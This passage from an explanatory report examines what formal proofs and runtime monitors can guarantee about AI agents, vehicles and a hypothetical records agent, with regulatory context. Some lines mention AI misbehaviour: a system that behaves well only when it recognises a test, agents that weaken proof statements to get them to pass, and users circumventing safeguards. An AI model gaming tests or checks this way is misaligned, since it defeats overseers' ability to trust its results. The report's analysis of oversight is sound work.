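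Proving the program itself leaves a smaller gap. CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, and most of it comes with a proof. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the known bugs were in the verified parts, and most were in the final stage, which expands and prints the instructions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result from feeding large numbers of generated inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib. The test exposed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in the unverified software that runs programs written in Lean.

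A proof can also apply to the right program but check too little of what people wanted from it. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an encoder for post-quantum cryptography passed its proof but was correct for only one set of parameters. A routine that derives encryption keys met every proof obligation even though its parts were transposed.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich went further than most by proving their theorem about the compiled bytes that the machine loads, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It still relies on the proof checker and their model of the computer. The theorem covers only safety properties. It limits what may appear on the screen if someone types "echo hello world", but a system that never displayed anything would satisfy it. They ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that the output does appear.

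### Monitoring the assumptions

Since nobody can rule out every false premise in advance, engineers add a monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a safe fallback when they don't match. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which nobody needs to understand, runs the system as long as a simpler backup controller could still return it to safety. If the monitor predicts that two more steps would put the system in a state from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes over. The proof about the advanced controller then only has to cover a short time, however long the system runs.

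For the records agent, a fallback that deletes unlawful data and then stops is enough to comply with Norm 2. It cannot prevent a violation of Norm 1, because the delivery that reveals the false assumption also breaks the norm. A monitor helps only if it warns the agent while the agent can still comply.

Wrong probabilities take longer to detect than forbidden events. If the court's grant rate drops from 0.7 to 0.2, a monitor could raise the alarm after four refusals in a row, which would occur less than 1 percent of the time at the old rate (0.3⁴). If one in ten actions is followed by a delivery, the chance that data have arrived by then is 34 percent. The monitor also relies on labels, so it can miss a deviation for the same reason the agent does.

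Monitoring nevertheless has the best record in practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, found that no other approach had demonstrated use in production. Monitoring's guarantees cover one or a few steps ahead. The survey also highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

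### Evidence from physical machines

The strongest physical test of verified software came from HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. These tests concerned break-ins, so they provide no evidence that a model of the helicopter's flight or of the weather would be accurate enough for a proof about where the helicopter goes.

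Many systems for robots and cars, including those of Rodríguez and Sánchez and of Halder and colleagues, have results only from simulation. Zhan and colleagues state that SENTINEL doesn't guarantee safety in the real world, because sensors are noisy, motors are imprecise and simulators leave out some of the physics. Even in simulation, safety depended on how GPT-5 received information about the scene. With text descriptions, 53.6 percent of its runs were safe, compared with 67.8 percent with camera images. Slightly fewer runs achieved the goal with images (54.8 percent) than with text (59.2 percent).

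### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use proofs to control AI systems far more capable than a records agent. Their "Guaranteed Safe AI" has a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. This is the earlier statement about M, E, P and F on a much larger scale. The definition requires the world model to cover *all* possible future effects that matter to the specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution.

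The case for the proposal begins with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. An advanced system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A deeper theory of engineering later brought failures below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison supports using theory and models, but bridge builders reached that figure with calculations and safety margins rather than proofs that no bridge would fall.

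In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work directly on the specific threats people worry about. Other critics cite the Perseverance rover's Mars landing. Engineers had verified the lander's onboard software, but their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer.

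*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees are about a model. It argues that the model must be correct but need not be exact. A model that specifies only that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature, and it can support a proof that nothing overheats. Such a model also does not need complete data about the starting conditions.

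Critics argue that predicting whether a virus will harm people would take a molecular simulation of an entire human body. The reply proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus does not infect people. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which its defenders accept.

This answers the claim that the task requires an impossibly detailed simulation, but two other difficulties remain. Only experiments can establish that the model of proteins and cell membranes includes every way a virus could enter a cell. The specification also does not cover every kind of harm, since a virus that cannot infect people could still destroy their crops.

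The method's defenders recommend it for well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains. They do not propose it for chatbots, because they consider safety in open conversation too hard to specify, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the proof relies on the model being correct, but people can inspect, test and reuse a written model, which they cannot do with informal confidence in an AI system. It is unclear how many important risks can be covered by a model that is cautious enough to be true and still permits useful work.

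#### Where the programme stands in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder in the United Kingdom, supports this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which changed direction in 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was less reason to fund specialised ones. He also wanted to move beyond controlling physical systems, and suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration.

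Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gave a second reason for the change. The programme had originally planned to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to developing tools for modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity its first application. Physical systems such as power grids remain a later aim. The funding call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was for the most ambitious security-critical systems that researchers can verify today.

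The choice of cybersecurity fits the critics' argument, because software is the domain that a model can represent most accurately. But the choice doesn't show that the critics are right about physical systems, which the programme has postponed but not abandoned.

### What cheaper proofs change

AI has greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified all 6,657 lines of xv6 in 102 days, including the time to build their method from scratch. Verifying seL4, which has about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work. The xv6 proof has about 1.6 million lines. AI agents helped write it, while the two researchers designed the plan and worked closely on the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the resulting paper.

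Companies have taken up the same approach. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, mentions Harmonic, whose agent fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that verification now saves more effort than it takes. The evidence is one specialist's own work, and the paper does not claim that other researchers would have the same experience.

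For agents with norms, the greatest benefit of easier proofs may be the ability to redo them when something changes. A changed requirement used to mean redoing much of the verification by hand. Now, if a monitor detects that courts can revoke orders, the office can correct the model and look for a new proof without waiting years. Easier proofs also make it practical to verify the software that runs the plan and blocks other channels. They don't provide data on how often courts grant requests, or show that a driver has become more aggressive.

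Another risk is that an AI agent trying to finish a proof can weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that produced formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The proof assistant Lean accepted 89.5 percent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original.

Proof checkers also have bugs. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe an error, fixed on 28 July, that let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic, cites such errors and a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that Lean had marked as verified as reasons to reject automated proof altogether. A more proportionate response is to use a second, independent checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not have the July bug, but the person who found that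 bug also showed that combining it with a separate error in nanoda, since fixed, could get a false proof past both checkers.

Independent checks are harder to achieve when AI does all the work. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs for checking the output of solvers, and no human read the parsers, the trusted parts that interpret the input. Review with concrete counterexamples found a spurious proof that the agents' own tests had missed. Using different proof checkers limited the risk of a shared mistake in the proofs, but nearly all the agents ran on the same AI model. If that model misunderstands a specification, the agents that write and review it may make the same mistake.

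## Judging a claim that an agent provably complies

A vendor who says that an agent "provably complies" has usually proved something narrower. A regulator, buyer or auditor can find out what was proved by asking six questions, preferably in this order, because examining the model is of little use if the formulas express the wrong rule.

1. Which norms does the proof cover? The vendor should supply each formula next to the text it came from, and a list of the rules that have no formula. "Privacy law" is not an answer.
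2. Who approved the formulas? Somebody who can interpret the rules should have labelled example traces, including some with exceptions and missed deadlines. It also helps to ask for a plan that the formulas reject. If the vendor can't produce one, the formulas may be true of everything.
3. Which model and assumptions does the proof use? The answer should include what the model rules out silently, such as a court revoking an order.
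4. Is the guarantee absolute, probabilistic or only about an optimal policy? A probability needs a unit. An agent with a 0.01 percent risk per task that does 50 tasks a day has about a 71 percent chance of at least one violation in 250 working days, if the tasks are independent. A theorem about the optimal policy doesn't cover a trained network that may be far from optimal, so the buyer needs measured violation rates as well.
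5. What does the agent do when no compliant action exists? It might stop, call a person or break the norm with the lowest rank. Some theorems count stopping as compliance.
6. What evidence from operation supports the premises? Useful evidence includes how often labels were wrong and how often an assumption failed. A log without alarms is worth little unless somebody has checked that the alarm works.

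### An invented claim about the records agent

Suppose a vendor offers the office a records agent and says it is "mathematically proven to comply with the privacy rules" and "broke no rule in 600 test runs".

The proof covers G(collect → authorised) and the original Norm 2, but not Norm 1, which forbids the agent even to hold personal data without an order. The simulation used the grant and delivery rates from the earlier examples, so data arrived without an order in about 4 percent of runs. About 25 of the 600 runs that "broke no rule" therefore broke Norm 1.

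Those 25 runs are also the only ones that tested Norm 2. With 95 percent confidence, the chance that a run breaks either formula is below 0.5 percent. But when unlawful data arrive, 25 successes only show that the agent mishandles the data less than about 11 percent of the time.

The office's lawyer agreed with the formulas on 30 example traces. None of these contained a late order, so nobody has settled whether a late order ends the duty to delete. This gap is harmless here because the original Norm 2 is the stricter version.

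Within the model, the guarantee is absolute and the agent always has a compliant action. But the model assumes that every deletion succeeds. The vendor says the agent keeps trying if the database is locked. The office should insist that the agent also alert somebody.

| Part of the claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, the plan never collects data without an order | proved | a model checker covered every answer from the court and every delivery |
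| In the model, the plan deletes unlawful data unread | proved | the same check |
| The formulas match the office's two rules | measured | the lawyer's verdicts on 30 traces |
| The program behaves like the plan | measured | 600 simulated runs, about 25 of them with unlawful data |
| The agent recognises a court order | measured | it rejected all 60 look-alike letters in a test, so it accepts fewer than 5 percent of such letters (95 percent confidence) |
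| Orders stay in force, and deletions succeed | assumed | none |
| The agent has no other way to open files | assumed | none |
| Nobody switches the agent off while a deletion is due | assumed | none |
| The agent never holds data without an order | not covered | the proof has no formula for it |

An accurate version of the first statement would be: "As long as court orders never lapse, deletions never fail and the agent follows its plan without interruption, it never collects data without an order and deletes any unlawful data unread." This version also assumes that the labels are correct and that the agent has no other channel. The office could write these conditions into the contract and decide who will check each one.

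### What law and standards ask for

#### United Nations rules on automated driving

The new UN rules require a manufacturer to provide a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, reports that no single validation method is enough and that the manufacturer must combine simulation, controlled testing and real-world data. Formal proof is not one of these methods and couldn't replace them. A manufacturer could still use a proof to support an argument in the safety case, since the draft that Sidley reviewed did not mandate any specific technology.

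Much of the rest of a safety case concerns what a proof assumes. The manufacturer has to describe the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, such as road types, weather and other traffic. In a proof, these would be part of the environment assumption E. The manufacturer must also monitor the vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events, which can reveal when E is false. The draft requires simulation tools to be credible and their limits understood, and an auditor could reasonably ask the same of the model behind a proof.

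These rules are not yet binding everywhere. The UN forum adopted a global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, but each country decides whether to make it law, and according to Sidley the United States almost certainly won't. A companion text on vehicle approval, draft UN Regulation No. 185, will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The guidance on what evidence to submit was still a draft in the spring (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), so there may be time for it to cover formal evidence.

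#### The UK's careful and competent driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it was designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to publish principles for judging safety. The principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to BIBA (2026), a trade body for insurance brokers, the government consulted on ten draft principles in summer 2026 and plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

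The Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) names simulation, track tests and real-world tests as sources of evidence, but does not mention formal proof. A proof about formalised traffic rules would fit best under the first of the draft principles, that vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British deployments are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. A probabilistic proof would give a result before deployment, but somebody would still have to estimate the model's probabilities from data, and for rare events those data are as scarce as the collision figures.

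#### The EU AI Act

Following a 2026 amendment, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the duties as risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Formal proof is not on that list, but a provider could include one in the technical documentation, and an auditor with the formulas could run the corresponding automata over the logs to look for violations.

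A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. A vendor therefore can't yet cite a harmonised standard on formal verification to show that its proof satisfies the Act.

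#### Safety standards

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, encourages explicit safety cases and a traceable link from each requirement to its tests. A formula with a proof fits this pattern well. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, for example when a sensor performs poorly in unexpected conditions. These hazards correspond to wrong labels and missing events in a proof.

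Two newer documents are ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, which covers autonomous products. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that these and the two older ones remain hard to apply consistently to complex systems that learn from data. An auditor who receives a proof about a car's planner should therefore spend most of the audit on the neural network that locates pedestrians for the planner.

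### When the law says "reasonable"

One objection to formalised norms is that some legal terms need judgement that a fixed formula cannot supply. An example is "careful and competent", which is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. When the Department for Transport asked for evidence on what it means, respondents described behaviours such as anticipating hazards but gave no clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the standard by reference to a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

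A formula can use only facts that its author listed beforehand, while an examiner or a judge can also consider facts nobody anticipated. One of the draft UK principles is that vehicles should be considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. An author could translate this as "keep at least 1.5 metres away", but that distance may be ample beside an adult waiting at a crossing and far too small beside a child chasing a ball. An exception for children would help with this case, but not with other cases the author didn't foresee.

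The usual reply is to use formulas to decide the clear cases and refer the rest to people. Regulations already contain both kinds of requirement. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes requirements with a metric, which a vehicle passes or fails, from general requirements, which need a convincing argument backed by quantified evidence.

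Suppose the privacy act required the office to destroy unlawfully held data "within a reasonable time". With time in days and *unlawful* short for hold ∧ ¬authorised, a lawyer might approve two formulas:

- Clear compliance: G(unlawful → F[0,1] delete)
- Clear violation: F(unlawful ∧ G[0,30] ¬delete)

The agent plans with the first formula. If it can't delete the data within a day, it asks the lawyer, who has time to consider the reason. A proof then shows that the agent stays within the cases the lawyer considers clearly lawful. This is a more modest claim than saying the agent always acts reasonably.

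Referring borderline cases to a person works well in an office but less well in a car, which can't wait for advice at 30 metres per second. The car has to avoid borderline situations where it can, and people judge the remaining ones afterwards. Buyers should also measure how much lawful work an agent refers, because one as cautious as Amazon's policy checker in its strictest setting would send most of it to a person.

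Even in the clear cases, a plan that satisfies the formula can be illegal. For example, if a court orders the office to preserve the data as evidence, deleting them within a day satisfies the first formula but violates the order. The lawyer therefore needs a way to suspend the rule, and the vendor's proof should cover what the agent does during the suspension.

### Who answers for weights and exceptions

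Under the draft UK principles, a regulated body is responsible for a vehicle's compliance and must ensure that it continues to satisfy the self-driving test, whichever engineer or language model wrote the formulas. The principles also limit the priorities this body may choose, because a vehicle should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. A rulebook that ranks lane keeping above distance from cyclists might break this rule, so an auditor should ask how each ranking changes the risk for cyclists, pedestrians and passengers separately.

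No comparable text assigns responsibility for the invented records agent, so the contract should. It could sensibly divide responsibility by the parts of the proof. The vendor would be responsible for the proof, for the software matching the plan and for the labels. The office would be responsible for the formulas, exceptions and weights, because the norms are its own and its lawyer can interpret them. It would also be responsible for assumptions about its own systems, such as whether deletions succeed.

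Each exception and weight then needs a record that names who approved it, when and why. Small changes need the same care as new rules. In the earlier example with three conflicting requirements, a slight change in the rewards, which an engineer could make in a settings file in seconds, was enough to make the agent read data unlawfully.
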